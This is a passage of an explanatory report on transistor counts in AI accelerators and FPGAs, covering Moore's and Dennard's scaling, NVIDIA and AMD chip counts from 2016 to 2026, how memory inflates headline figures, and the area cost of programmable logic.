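# Transistor counts in leading chips, their projected growth, and the computing needed for advanced AI

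## What does a transistor count tell you?

A chip's transistor count is the number of transistors its maker says it contains, and it is the most common measure of a chip's complexity. In 1965 the cheapest integrated circuits held about 50 components each. Rubin, the AI processor NVIDIA announced in January 2026, holds 336 billion transistors by NVIDIA's count. Forecasters have extrapolated this growth for decades, often to estimate when a computer on the scale of the human brain would become cheap. How reliable these forecasts are depends on what a transistor count measures.

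### Switches, logic and memory

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. In the type that nearly all digital chips use, current flows between two terminals, and the voltage on a third terminal, the gate, turns that current on or off. The output of one transistor can drive the gate of the next, so designers can wire transistors into circuits that compute. Four transistors make a circuit called a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. With enough NAND gates, a designer can build a circuit for any digital function, including addition and multiplication.

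Transistors also store data. In SRAM, the fast memory on the processor, a bit usually takes six transistors. Four form a loop that holds the value, and two let the rest of the chip read or change it. DRAM, the cheaper memory outside the processor, needs only one transistor per bit, plus a capacitor to hold the charge.

A factory prints many copies of a circuit on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. The package is the unit that a customer buys and mounts on a board, and it may hold several dies. An accelerator, such as a data-centre GPU or Google's TPU, is a chip designed to do the matrix arithmetic of AI quickly. Its package usually holds stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a form of DRAM, beside the processor. An FPGA, or field-programmable gate array, is a chip whose circuits the owner can reconfigure after manufacture.

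The machine that prints a die's pattern limits the die's size, because it can expose only a little over 800 square millimetres at a time. Engineers call this area the reticle limit. Each of the two main dies in Rubin measures around 800 square millimetres, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026). NVIDIA had no room to make one die much larger, so it put two in a package and linked them to work as a single GPU.

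Transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, separates progress in manufacturing from increases in chip size. Half of Rubin's 336 billion transistors on 800 square millimetres is about 210 million per square millimetre. Intel's 4004 microprocessor, from 1971, had fewer than 200 per square millimetre on a die of 12 square millimetres. Density therefore rose about a millionfold, while die area rose less than seventyfold. Manufacturers sell each generation of chipmaking technology under the name of a process node, such as "3 nm". These names once referred to the size of a feature on the chip but no longer do.

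### What Moore predicted

Gordon Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chipmaker, when he published the observation now called Moore's law. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) argued that there is a number of components per circuit at which each component costs least. Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the price of the silicon and its package over more of them, but past some point defects spoil so many of the larger circuits that the cost per component rises again. Moore put the cheapest size at 50 components in 1965, judged that it had been doubling roughly every year, and projected 1,000 components for 1970 and 65,000 for 1975. He drew his trend line through only five data points, covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

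In 1965, Moore counted components, which include resistors and diodes as well as transistors. His figure was the number per chip that minimised the cost of each component, not the most that anyone could fit on a chip. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) instead plotted the most complex circuits on the market, which is closer to what people mean by Moore's law today.

The 1975 paper also took the growth apart. Annual doubling since 1959 implied a rise of about 65,000-fold. Chips had grown about 20 times in area, and finer lines had raised density about 32 times, which together account for a factor of 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness": designers had stopped giving so much silicon to isolation and wiring, and had shrunk the components themselves towards the smallest size that the printing allowed. This was the largest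 of his three factors, and it was nearly used up. The newest memory chips packed their components almost as tightly as geometry permits, so Moore allowed at most another factor of four from that source. He expected growth to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. The revision is bigger than it may look, since ten years of annual doubling multiply a count by 1,024 and ten years of the slower rate multiply it by 32. (The popular figure of 18 months appears in neither paper.)

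Many people in the industry use Moore's law to describe speed, though neither version of the law is about speed. In a keynote recorded in NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026), chief executive Jensen Huang said that Moore's law "was about getting performance doubling every couple of years" and that it had run out of steam. The confusion did little harm for about thirty years, because smaller transistors were also faster.

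### Why smaller transistors stopped being faster

Robert Dennard and his colleagues worked out the reason in 1974. Suppose a manufacturer shrinks every dimension of a transistor by a factor *k* and lowers its voltage by the same factor.

- The transistor takes up *k*² times less area, so *k*² times as many fit on the die.
- Its capacitance, which sets how much charge each switching has to move, falls by *k*, and it can switch *k* times faster.
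- The energy of one switching goes as capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls by *k*³. With *k* times as many switchings per second, the power that each transistor draws falls by *k*².

Power and area shrink by the same factor, so the heat from each square millimetre stays the same. With *k* at 1.4, a manufacturer can fit twice as many transistors in the same area, each 1.4 times as fast, without producing more heat. Moore had described this qualitatively in 1965, writing that shrinking the dimensions allows higher speed for the same power per unit area. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) calls Dennard's rules necessary but not sufficient for Moore's law, because without them a chip that keeps gaining transistors eventually produces heat faster than any cooling system can remove it.

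The rules stopped working in the mid-2000s because of voltage limits. Rambus, a company that sells memory-interface technology, explains that neither the operating voltage nor the threshold voltage, at which a transistor turns on, can keep falling. A transistor with a very low threshold never turns fully off, and billions of leaking transistors waste a lot of power. If the voltage stays fixed, the energy per switch falls only by a factor of *k*. The faster clock cancels that saving, so each transistor draws as much power as its larger predecessor did, and fitting twice as many into the same area doubles the heat.

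Chipmakers responded by holding clock speeds down. They also changed the transistor itself. Mark Bohr of Intel, quoted by Rambus, lists strained silicon, metal gates and multiple-gate designs among the inventions that had to supplement plain shrinking. But the extra transistors now went mostly into doing more things at once, and GPUs are an extreme example. Since then, a higher transistor count has not implied faster transistors. Heat has remained a constraint even at steady clock speeds, because at a fixed voltage each shrink still increases the power per square millimetre. NVIDIA, for example, cools its Rubin racks with liquid.

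### Operations and number formats

A chip's speed can be measured in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations it does each second. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. Multiplying the list (1.5, 2, 4) by the list (2, 0.5, 3) item by item and adding up the results takes three multiplications and two additions, or five FLOP. A language model spends most of its time on calculations like this, with lists thousands of items long.

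Several other measures follow from these two. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak FLOP/s that a real workload achieves. A thousand accelerators with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, running at 40% utilisation for thirty days, supply about 10²⁴ FLOP. Price-performance is FLOP/s per dollar of hardware, or FLOP per dollar of rented time. Human-scale computation means enough FLOP/s to match a stated estimate for the human brain, and these estimates differ enormously.

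A speed in FLOP/s means little without the number format, which is how many bits represent each number. For example, a 16-bit format stores π as 3.140625. Four bits allow only sixteen patterns, and the nearest value in the usual 4-bit floating-point format is 3, although practical systems recover some accuracy by giving blocks of numbers a shared scale factor. Shorter numbers need smaller multipliers and less data movement, so the same silicon can process more of them. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years* lists a Rubin GPU with 336 billion transistors that reaches 50 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations) in NVIDIA's 4-bit format when running a finished model. The same chip reaches 4 petaFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 0.033 petaFLOP/s in the 64-bit arithmetic that much scientific work requires.

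### The six trillion transistors

The count also depends on which components are included. At a conference in Washington before Rubin's launch, Huang held up a board with two Rubin GPUs and one Vera, NVIDIA's new central processor, and said it contained six trillion transistors. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's new six-trillion transistor Vera Rubin 'superchip' for AI* pointed out that this would take thirty dies of 200 billion transistors each, and the board has four GPU dies. The article called NVIDIA's counting method unclear and assumed that the total included all the memory. TechSpot gave the same six trillion figure for "the liquid-cooled system", in a passage about the rack, which holds 36 such boards. NVIDIA's figure for the rack is 220 trillion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026).

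Memory explains nearly all of the gap. Two Rubin packages together have 672 billion transistors, and Wccftech gives the Vera processor 227 billion. That makes 0.9 trillion, about 15% of Huang's figure. Mujtaba reports a further 2.5 trillion transistors in each GPU's HBM4 memory (the current generation of HBM). Adding the memory for both GPUs brings the board to 5.9 trillion, so 36 boards have 212 trillion. Switch and network chips, or rounding, could account for the rest of the 220 trillion.

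Mujtaba does not cite an NVIDIA document for the 2.5 trillion figure, but it matches the GPU's memory capacity. Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM4, or 2.47 trillion bits in the binary gigabytes that memory makers use. At one transistor per bit, that is about 2.5 trillion transistors. PC Gamer's guess was therefore half right. The total appears to include the GPUs' memory but not the central processor's, because Vera's 1.5 terabytes of separate DRAM would alone add at least 12 trillion transistors.

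| What one counts | Processors only | With HBM4 |
|---|---|---|
| One Rubin compute die | at most 168 billion | – |
| One Rubin package | 336 billion | about 2.8 trillion |
| One Vera Rubin board | about 0.9 trillion | about 5.9 trillion (NVIDIA: six trillion) |
| One rack of 36 boards | about 32 trillion | about 212 trillion (NVIDIA: 220 trillion) |

The figure for a single die is an upper bound, because the package also holds smaller dies that only handle communication. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, describes two of them, one for the link to the Vera processor and one for the links to other GPUs.

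About 85% of the "six trillion" are thus memory cells, which store data but do no arithmetic. PC Gamer put the board at 60 times the 92 billion transistors of NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a gaming GPU, but the board's count includes memory and the RTX 5090's does not. Counting only the processors, the ratio is about ten. The fairest way to compare accelerators across years is to count the transistors in each package without its memory stacks, although a maker can still double that count by putting two dies in the package instead of one.

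### Where the transistors go

Many of the 336 billion transistors do no arithmetic either. *Inside NVIDIA Rubin GPU Architecture* describes 224 processor blocks that share the silicon with a large central cache, memory controllers, a decoding unit, and the circuits that connect the GPU to its neighbours and to the host computer. The count includes the transistors in all of these, as well as those in spare blocks. A die near the reticle limit is likely to have a defect somewhere, which is Moore's yield problem of 1965 on a far larger scale. Chip designers therefore commonly include more copies of a block than the product needs, so that the factory can switch off the faulty ones, whose transistors are still counted. NVIDIA's article gives the figure of 224 but not the number of blocks physically on the silicon.

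The share of transistors used for on-chip memory varies from chip to chip. The Vera processor's main caches total 338 megabytes, which at six transistors per bit takes about 16 billion of its 227 billion transistors. The Groq 3, a chip that NVIDIA sells for running finished models at high speed, has 98 billion transistors and 500 megabytes of SRAM, so roughly a quarter of its transistors store data. According to Mujtaba, it does 1.2 petaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, compared with Rubin's 17.5. Rubin does about four times as much arithmetic per transistor. However, the Groq chip can read its SRAM at 150 terabytes per second, while Rubin reads its HBM4 at 22 terabytes per second.

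## How fast have transistor counts grown in AI accelerators?

NVIDIA's largest data-centre GPU had 15.3 billion transistors in 2016 and 336 billion in 2026, not counting the memory stacks in the package. The count doubled about every 2.2 years, close to the rate Moore predicted in 1975. However, the 2016 package held one processor die and the 2026 package holds two, so the count per die doubled only every 2.9 years. It has grown even more slowly since 2020.

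### The record since 2016

NVIDIA and AMD, its main rival in GPUs, publish transistor counts for nearly every generation. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips designed by other firms, makes the processor dies for both. NVIDIA (2020) lists the transistor count, area and manufacturing process of the P100, V100 and A100, and NVIDIA (2022) lists them for the H100. *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform*, a conference talk by two NVIDIA engineers (Tirumala and Wong, 2024), lists 208 billion transistors on more than 1,600 square millimetres for Blackwell. NVIDIA describes Rubin's two dies as reticle-limited but doesn't state their area, so the table uses HWCooling's estimate of around 800 square millimetres each.

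| Accelerator | Year | Process | Dies | Silicon area (mm²) | Transistors (billion) | Density (million per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA P100 | 2016 | 16 nm | 1 | 610 | 15.3 | 25 |
| NVIDIA V100 | 2017 | 12 nm | 1 | 815 | 21.1 | 26 |
| NVIDIA A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 1 | 826 | 54.2 | 66 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 2022 | 4N | 1 | 814 | 80 | 98 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | 2024 | 4NP | 2 | just over 1,600 | 208 | about 130 |
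| NVIDIA Rubin | 2026 | 3 nm | 2 | about 1,600 (estimate) | 336 | about 210 |
| AMD MI250X | 2021 | 6 nm | 2 | – | 58.2 | – |
| AMD MI300X | 2023 | 5 and 6 nm | 12 | – | 153 | – |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 3 and 6 nm | 10 | – | 185 | – |
| AMD MI455X | 2026 | 2 and 3 nm | 12 | – | 320 | – |

The MI455X figure comes from AMD, which dates the launch to 23 July 2026. The other three AMD counts are the ones usually quoted. The MI355X count agrees with ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026), which reports that the MI455X has 72% more transistors than its predecessor, implying about 186 billion for the MI355X. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Huawei also design AI accelerators, but they publish transistor counts only occasionally or not at all, and their chips do not form a series suitable for fitting a trend.

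The AMD rows have no areas because AMD's specification for the MI455X does not list one, and because area is ambiguous for a chip with stacked dies. Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* describes eight compute dies on top of two larger dies that hold cache and wiring, with two more dies at the side for communication. If the area includes the lower dies, density describes the manufacturing. Otherwise, it describes how much AMD fits into a given footprint, and it would jump whenever AMD stacked another layer. AMD also uses different processes for the dies, with 2 nm for the compute dies, which gain most from it, and 3 nm for the rest.

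All these counts include spare processor blocks that are switched off in the finished product. The A100's die has 128 blocks, of which 108 work. NVIDIA lists 144 blocks on the H100's die and sells one version with 132 working and another with 114, but both count as 80-billion-transistor chips. In the P100, 56 of 60 blocks work, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces Tesla P100 Accelerator*. The share of blocks switched off therefore ranges from about 7% to 21%. This hardly affects growth measured over ten years, but it could distort a comparison between two neighbouring generations.

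### From two counts to a growth rate

Transistor counts grew 22-fold in ten years, from 15.3 billion to 336 billion. That is 4.46 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 22), or one every 2.2 years. The equivalent annual growth rate is 36%, since the tenth root of 22 is 1.36.

A growth rate calculated from only the first and last chips could be unrepresentative. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of all six NVIDIA transistor counts gives the same rate, a doubling every 2.2 years.

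Half of Rubin's total is 168 billion transistors per die, 11 times the P100's count. That is 3.46 doublings in ten years, or one every 2.9 years, equivalent to 27% a year. The fitted line again gives about the same rate. Since 168 billion is an upper bound, the true rate per die is slightly lower.

Over a decade, growth of 36% a year compounds to a factor of 22, compared with 11 at 27% a year.

### Density, area and the second die

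A package's count is the number of dies, times the area of each die, times the density. The same is true of growth in the count, so the factor of 22 splits into three parts:

22 ≈ 2 (dies) × 1.31 (area per die) × 8.4 (density)

Because these factors multiply, their contributions can be compared in doublings. Density contributed 3.1 doublings (about 69% of the growth), the second die contributed one (22%), and larger dies contributed 0.4 (9%). Rubin's area is an estimate, but the split does not depend much on it. If each die measured 850 square millimetres instead of 800, the area factor would rise to 1.39 and the density factor would fall to 7.9.

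Density alone doubled about every 3.3 years, but its share of the growth in transistor counts varied widely from one generation to the next.

| Step | Count | Dies | Area per die | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 to V100 (2016–17) | × 1.38 | × 1 | × 1.34 | × 1.03 |
| V100 to A100 (2017–20) | × 2.57 | × 1 | × 1.01 | × 2.53 |
| A100 to H100 (2020–22) | × 1.48 | × 1 | × 0.99 | × 1.50 |
| H100 to Blackwell (2022–24) | × 2.60 | × 2 | about × 0.98 | about × 1.32 |
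| Blackwell to Rubin (2024–26) | × 1.62 | × 1 | about × 1 | about × 1.6 |

Nearly all of the V100's extra transistors came from a bigger die. TSMC's 12 nm process was barely denser than its 16 nm process, so NVIDIA made the die a third larger. That brought it close to the reticle limit, and no NVIDIA die since has been more than about 1% larger. For the next five years, transistor counts could rise only as fast as density.

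NVIDIA added a second die with Blackwell. The transistor count rose 2.6 times, the largest step in the table, but the count per die rose only from 80 to 104 billion. Measured in doublings, the second die accounts for nearly three-quarters of the increase. Manufacturing improvements contributed little this time, because TSMC's 4N and 4NP processes are both refinements of its 5 nm generation. Much of the 30% gain in density probably came from design, such as tighter layouts or a different mix of circuits, since some kinds of circuits pack more densely than others on the same process.

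Tirumala and Wong explain that connections within a die are the densest, fastest and most energy-efficient, which is why NVIDIA fills the reticle before adding a second die. A 10-terabyte-per-second link joins Blackwell's two dies along one edge. AMD instead splits its chip into many smaller dies. A defect then wastes less silicon, and AMD can choose a manufacturing process for each die, but more data has to cross between dies.

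Rubin kept two dies of about the same size as Blackwell's, so almost all of its 1.6-fold increase in transistor count came from higher density. According to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, Rubin is made on TSMC's 3 nm process, a full generation beyond Blackwell's. The increase from the A100 to the H100 was similar and also came from a new process, with die size unchanged.

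Between 2022 and 2026, the transistor count per package grew 4.2 times, doubling every 1.9 years. The count per die grew 2.1 times, doubling every 3.7 years. Growth per package has therefore sped up since the H100, while growth per die has been slower than in the previous decade. NVIDIA could raise the package count again by putting four dies in a package. HWCooling, citing unofficial reports, says that NVIDIA planned such a version of Rubin but cancelled it over technical problems.

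### Bigger blocks, and not much more cache

Added memory does not appear to have driven the growth in NVIDIA's transistor counts, although memory cells are an easy way to raise a count because a designer can copy one small circuit millions of times. In NVIDIA's comparison of the P100 and A100, the registers, shared memory and main cache add up to about 21 megabytes for the P100 and 87 for the A100. At six transistors per bit, these memories take about 7% of the P100's transistors and 8% of the A100's. The A100's main cache is ten times as large, but the rest of the chip grew as well.

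By contrast, AMD replaced the MI355X's two largest caches, which totaled 288 megabytes, with a single 192-megabyte cache in its latest chip, the MI455X, according to Tom's Hardware. By the same arithmetic, these caches fell from about 8% of the transistors to 3%, while the total transistor count rose by 135 billion.

Most of NVIDIA's extra transistors went into making each processor block more complex. Rubin has 224 working blocks, four times the P100's 56. The number of transistors per working block grew by a factor of 5.5, from about 270 million to 1.5 billion, including each block's share of the cache and communication circuits. Much of a modern block is hardware for matrix arithmetic, which the P100 did not have.

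### How much the rate depends on the starting point

Although the P100 is a natural starting point, it was NVIDIA's first data-centre GPU on a new process and had nearly twice as many transistors as its predecessor. AnandTech gives 8 billion transistors for the chip in the 2015 M40 and 7.1 billion for the one in the 2013 K40, both made on TSMC's 28 nm process. PC Gamer's *Nvidia Pascal P100 architecture deep dive* gives their areas as 601 and 551 square millimetres, so both have about 13 million transistors per square millimetre. The P100 had almost double that density a year after the M40.

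The doubling time up to Rubin therefore depends on which chip one starts from.

| Starting chip | Years to Rubin | Doubling time per package | Doubling time per die |
|---|---|---|---|
| K40 (2013) | 13 | 2.3 years | 2.8 years |
| M40 (2015) | 11 | 2.0 years | 2.5 years |
| P100 (2016) | 10 | 2.2 years | 2.9 years |
| V100 (2017) | 9 | 2.3 years | 3.0 years |
| A100 (2020) | 6 | 2.3 years | 3.7 years |
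| H100 (2022) | 4 | 1.9 years | 3.7 years |
| Blackwell (2024) | 2 | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |

Over periods of six years or more, transistor counts per package have doubled fairly steadily, every 2.0 to 2.3 years. Rates measured over short periods are much less reliable. The rate since the H100 includes the one-off gain from adding a second die, and would give a 36-fold increase over ten years. The rate since Blackwell excludes that gain, and would give an 11-fold increase. Growth per die has more clearly slowed, since every starting point from 2020 onwards except the last gives a slower rate than the longer periods do. The exception, Blackwell to Rubin, is weak evidence of a recovery because it covers a single step that included a full change of process.

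The end date matters too, because makers do not raise the count every year. TweakTown's *NVIDIA details Blackwell Ultra GB300* (2025) reports that Blackwell Ultra has the same 208 billion transistors as the original Blackwell. Measured from the P100, the doubling time was 2.4 years at the end of 2025, but fell to 2.2 years a month later when NVIDIA announced Rubin.

### AMD's faster and bumpier growth

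AMD's transistor count rose from 58.2 billion in the MI250X to 320 billion in the MI455X five years later. This 5.5-fold increase amounts to a doubling every 2.0 years, slightly faster than NVIDIA's ten-year rate. Growth was uneven, with the count increasing by a factor of 2.6 from the MI250X to the MI300X, 1.2 from the MI300X to the MI355X, and 1.7 from the MI355X to the MI455X. Starting from the MI300X instead gives a doubling time of 2.8 years.

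The reason is again packaging. AMD went from two dies to twelve in 2023, a year before NVIDIA went from one to two. For a while AMD had a large lead, with nearly twice as many transistors in the MI300X as in the H100, but NVIDIA's Blackwell then overtook it. The companies' latest chips, NVIDIA's Rubin and AMD's MI455X, are within 5% of each other. Since the two companies reached similar totals through different design changes, transistor counts per package seem to be a reasonable guide to what the industry can build at a given time, even though each company's own counts grow unevenly.

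ServeTheHome attributes much of the MI455X's 72% increase to the 2 nm process. That is plausible, but without die areas there is no way to separate the density gain from any increase in total silicon. The count per die doesn't help either, because it depends on die size. AMD chose small dies, so the MI455X averages 27 billion transistors per die, fewer than half as many as the A100 of 2020. Growth in transistors per die is a useful measure for NVIDIA because it has kept its dies near the reticle limit since 2017.

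### Counting the memory by accident

A far larger error comes from comparing a count that includes memory with one that leaves it out. The Register's *Nvidia's Tesla P100 has 15 billion transistors, 21TFLOPS* (2016) noted that the P100's total becomes 150 billion with its memory stacks included, and NVIDIA advertises the larger figure on its page about Pascal, the architecture behind the P100. At one transistor per bit, the P100's 16 gigabytes of HBM2 memory add 137 billion transistors to the processor's 15.3 billion, for a total of about 152 billion.

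Counting memory in one year but not the other distorts the growth rate much more than the choice of whether to count it. Comparing that page's 150 billion for 2016, which includes memory, with the 336 billion in a Rubin specification for 2026, which does not, makes the count appear to little more than double in ten years. The opposite mistake, comparing 15.3 billion without memory to Rubin's 2.8 trillion with it, gives a doubling every 16 months. Including memory in both years gives an increase of about 18 times, or a doubling every 2.4 years. This is close to the rate for processors alone because memory capacity rose 18 times over the same period.

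### Wafer-scale chips

Cerebras, an American company, makes the processors with the most transistors. It keeps a square of silicon about 215 millimetres on a side as one chip instead of cutting the wafer into dies. The printing machine still exposes one reticle-sized field at a time, so Cerebras adds wiring across the gaps between neighbouring fields. The design includes spare cores and routes data around faulty ones because every wafer has defects. The company's second chip, the WSE-2, has 2.6 trillion transistors in 84 fields. Its successor, the WSE-3 of 2024, is usually said to have 4 trillion.

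Including Cerebras's wafer-scale chips in the series for GPUs would distort the growth rate. The record would jump from tens of billions of transistors to 2.6 trillion around 2020. TSMC made both the WSE-2 and the A100 on a 7 nm process, so the jump would reflect the decision not to cut the wafer rather than an advance in manufacturing. The WSE-2 has 48 times as many transistors as the A100 on 56 times as much silicon, so its density is lower, at about 56 million per square millimetre against 66 million. A fair comparison would set one WSE-2 against the 60 or so A100-sized dies that fit on a wafer, which would have more transistors in total.

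The WSE-2 is also hard to compare with chips like the A100 because its transistor count includes its main memory, while theirs leave out HBM. The WSE-2 holds its data in 40 gigabytes of SRAM spread across the wafer. At six transistors per bit, that SRAM uses about 2 trillion of the chip's 2.6 trillion transistors. The remaining 0.6 trillion is about what a dozen A100s have outside their main on-chip memories.

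Of the three sources of growth, only density can raise the transistor count of Cerebras's wafer-scale chips. The square chip already nearly fills the industry's 300 mm wafers, so Cerebras cannot enlarge it, and there is no second die to add. The count rose by a factor of 1.54 from the WSE-2 to the WSE-3, as TSMC's process went from 7 nm to 5 nm. NVIDIA's density rose by a similar factor, 1.50, from the A100 to the H100, which were made on processes of the same two generations.

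## How have transistor counts grown in programmable chips (FPGAs), and what do those transistors buy?

The largest FPGAs had 70 million transistors in 1997 and 92 billion by about 2021. The count doubled every 2.3 years, close to the rate for AI accelerators. Most of an FPGA's transistors make it reconfigurable, so it needs many times more transistors than a fixed chip to do the same job.

### How an FPGA works

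The basic component of an FPGA is the lookup table, a small memory that stores a circuit's output for every possible input. A table with six inputs has 64 input combinations, so it stores 64 bits. To make a NAND gate, an engineer picks two of the inputs and fills the table with 0 wherever both are 1 and 1 everywhere else. With different contents, the same table can compute any other function of its six inputs. Each table sits beside a flip-flop, a circuit that holds one bit from one clock tick to the next.

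This flexibility requires extra transistors. A NAND gate on a fixed chip takes four. A lookup table's 64 bits take six transistors each, or 384 in total, not counting the circuit that selects the right bit. One table can usually replace several gates, but rarely the 96 NAND gates that 384 transistors could make.

The wiring takes up even more of the chip. A grid of wires runs between the tables, with electronic switches where wires meet. Configuration memory holds the setting of every switch and the contents of every table. The engineer describes a circuit in a specialised language, and software works out the settings and loads them. Kuon and Rose (2007), in *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs*, modelled a chip similar to the Virtex-E, a commercial FPGA from around 2000. In their model, lookup tables and flip-flops filled only 3.4% of the area of a block of logic and its neighbouring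 wiring.

FPGA makers recover some of the loss with hard blocks, which are fixed circuits for common jobs such as multiplication, memory and networking. Voogel, Frans and colleagues (2020), in *Xilinx Versal Premium*, estimate that the networking and encryption blocks on their largest chip would take 17 million lookup tables to build from programmable logic, five times the 3.4 million on the whole chip.

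### The record since 1997

Xilinx, which AMD bought in 2022, designed most of the record-holders. Intel sold the Stratix 10.

| FPGA | Year | Process | Transistors (billion) | Logic cells (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtex | 1997 | – | 0.07 | – |
| Virtex-4 | 2004 | 90 nm | 1 | – |
| Virtex-7 2000T | 2011 | 28 nm | 6.8 | 1.95 |
| Virtex UltraScale VU440 | 2015 | 20 nm | 20 | 5.5 |
| Stratix 10 GX 10M | 2019 | 14 nm | 43.3 | – |
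| Virtex UltraScale+ VU19P | 2020 | 16 nm | 35 | 8.9 |
| Versal Premium VP1802 | about 2021 | 7 nm | 92 | 7.4 |
| Versal Premium VP1902 | 2023 | 7 nm | not published | 18.5 |

Xilinx and AMD advertise FPGA capacity in logic cells. A logic cell is smaller than a lookup table, so the VP1902's 18.5 million logic cells correspond to 8.46 million lookup tables.

Three of the transistor counts trace back to Xilinx. Xilinx (2011) announced the 6.8 billion figure. Tom's Hardware's *Xilinx Introduces World's Largest FPGA With 35 Billion Transistors* reported the VU19P's count from the company's launch. Voogel and colleagues, who worked at Xilinx, listed 92 billion for a chip whose other specifications match the VP1802. The other four counts are the figures usually quoted. The dates are less certain than the counts. Xilinx presented the 92-billion-transistor chip in August 2020, although lists often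 date it to 2021. ServeTheHome recalled seeing a VU19P in 2019 in its article *AMD Versal Premium VP1902 Next-Gen Chiplet FPGA at Hot Chips 2023* (2023).

Transistor counts grew from 6.8 billion in 2011 to 92 billion in 2021, a factor of 13.5. That is 3.8 doublings, or one every 2.7 years. Ending at the August 2020 presentation gives one every 2.3 years, but that compares a chip Xilinx was already shipping with one it was only describing, so 2.7 years is probably the fairer figure. Growth was faster before 2011, with counts doubling every 1.8 years between 1997 and 2004 and every 2.5 years between 2004 and 2011.

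AMD appears to have stopped publishing transistor counts for its largest FPGAs. Neither Gaitonde's *AMD Next-Generation FPGA Built From Chiplets* (2023) nor the specifications in AMD's *Versal Premium VP1902 Adaptive SoC* include a count for the VP1902. ServeTheHome's *AMD Versal Premium Gen2 at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives no count for the newest family and says AMD showed "a lot of use cases rather than specs".

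Logic capacity is a poor basis for estimating the VP1902's missing transistor count. The VU19P has about 3,900 transistors per logic cell and the VP1802 has about 12,400, because the VP1802 devotes much more silicon to hard blocks. Applying those two ratios to the VP1902 gives estimates from 73 to 230 billion transistors.

Gaitonde gives 330,000 logic cells for the largest FPGA of 2006 and 18.5 million for the VP1902, so capacity doubled every 2.9 years. Growth may have stalled since. In April 2026, AMD's *A Leader in Hardware-Assisted Verification* still described the VP1902 as the world's largest adaptive SoC (AMD's term for an FPGA with built-in processors), and ServeTheHome gives only 3.3 million logic cells for the largest device in the newest family.

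### Several dies in a package, ten years before GPUs

The Virtex-7 2000T was an early example of multi-die packaging, which later raised transistor counts in AI accelerators. According to Semiconductor Digest's *Xilinx FPGA boasts 6.8B transistors* (2011), Xilinx placed four dies side by side on a silicon interposer (a piece of silicon that carries only wiring) with more than 10,000 connections. TSMC (2013) announced that all of Xilinx's 28 nm multi-die families had reached volume production. Among AI accelerators, AMD's two-die MI250X followed in 2021 and NVIDIA's Blackwell in 2024.

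FPGAs are easy to split between dies because they already consist of repeated blocks joined by programmable wiring. Gaitonde describes the links between dies as "a bunch of wires" that extend the wiring on each die. Software divides a customer's circuit among the dies, and the customer can treat the package as a single large chip.

Xilinx also had a strong financial reason to use several small dies. Voogel and colleagues explain that the cost of a single die rises exponentially with its area, while the cost of a package of small, tested dies rises only in proportion to their total area. Xilinx could therefore keep each die far below the reticle limit. Gaitonde adds that one die design can serve a whole range of products, with one, two or more copies in each package.

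The VP1802 also has four dies, so none of the growth between 2011 and 2021 came from adding dies. The count per die doubled every 2.7 years, the same rate as the count per package and close to the rate for NVIDIA's dies. NVIDIA's count per package grew faster than Xilinx's largely because Xilinx had already moved to several dies by 2011.

### The cost of programmability

Kuon and Rose measured how much an FPGA loses by being programmable. They took circuits from a public library and from projects at the University of Toronto, and implemented each one both on an FPGA and as a layout for an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), a chip whose function is fixed. The FPGA was a Stratix II, which TSMC made on a 90 nm process, and the ASIC layouts used a 90 nm process from STMicroelectronics. Because different software produced the two versions, Kuon and Rose rejected any circuit where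 the number of registers differed by more than 5%.

They then compared silicon area, delay and dynamic power (the power used by switching). Delay is the time a signal needs to get through the slowest path in the circuit, which sets the highest possible clock speed. The table gives the average ratio of FPGA to ASIC for each measure. The lower delay figure is for the fastest grade of Stratix II on sale, and the higher one is for the slowest.

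| Parts of the FPGA that the circuit used | Area | Delay | Dynamic power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmable logic only | 35 | 3.4–4.6 | 14 |
| Logic and hard multipliers | 25 | 3.5–4.6 | 12 |
| Logic and hard memory | 33 | 3.5–4.8 | 14 |
| Logic, multipliers and memory | 18 | 3.0–4.1 | 7.1 |

For circuits that used only programmable logic, the area ratio ranged from 17 to 54. The differences in area and speed multiply, so a circuit that takes up 35 times the area and runs 3.4 to 4.6 times slower does about 120 to 160 times less work per square millimetre. For circuits that used both multipliers and memory, the reduction is about 54 to 74 times.

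The area ratio depends heavily on how well a circuit suits the hard blocks. Kuon and Rose counted only the blocks that each circuit used, which understates the FPGA's area, since a customer pays for the idle blocks too. But they also estimated that a design using every block on the Stratix II fully would need only 4.7 times the area. Earlier measurements that they review range from 7 to 88 times, and the lowest comes from a study of chips with hard blocks.

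These results are from 2007, and current FPGAs have many more kinds of hard block. But a newer process would not remove the penalty for a circuit built from lookup tables, because that penalty comes from the structure of the chip. Xilinx's own figures for the Virtex-7 2000T also suggest a large penalty. The company equated the chip's 2 million logic cells to 20 million ASIC gates. At four transistors per gate, a fixed chip would need 80 million transistors for that logic. The FPGA has 6.8 billion, or 85 times as many, but this ratio overstates the penalty somewhat because the FPGA's total includes memory and other hard blocks.

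### Arithmetic per transistor

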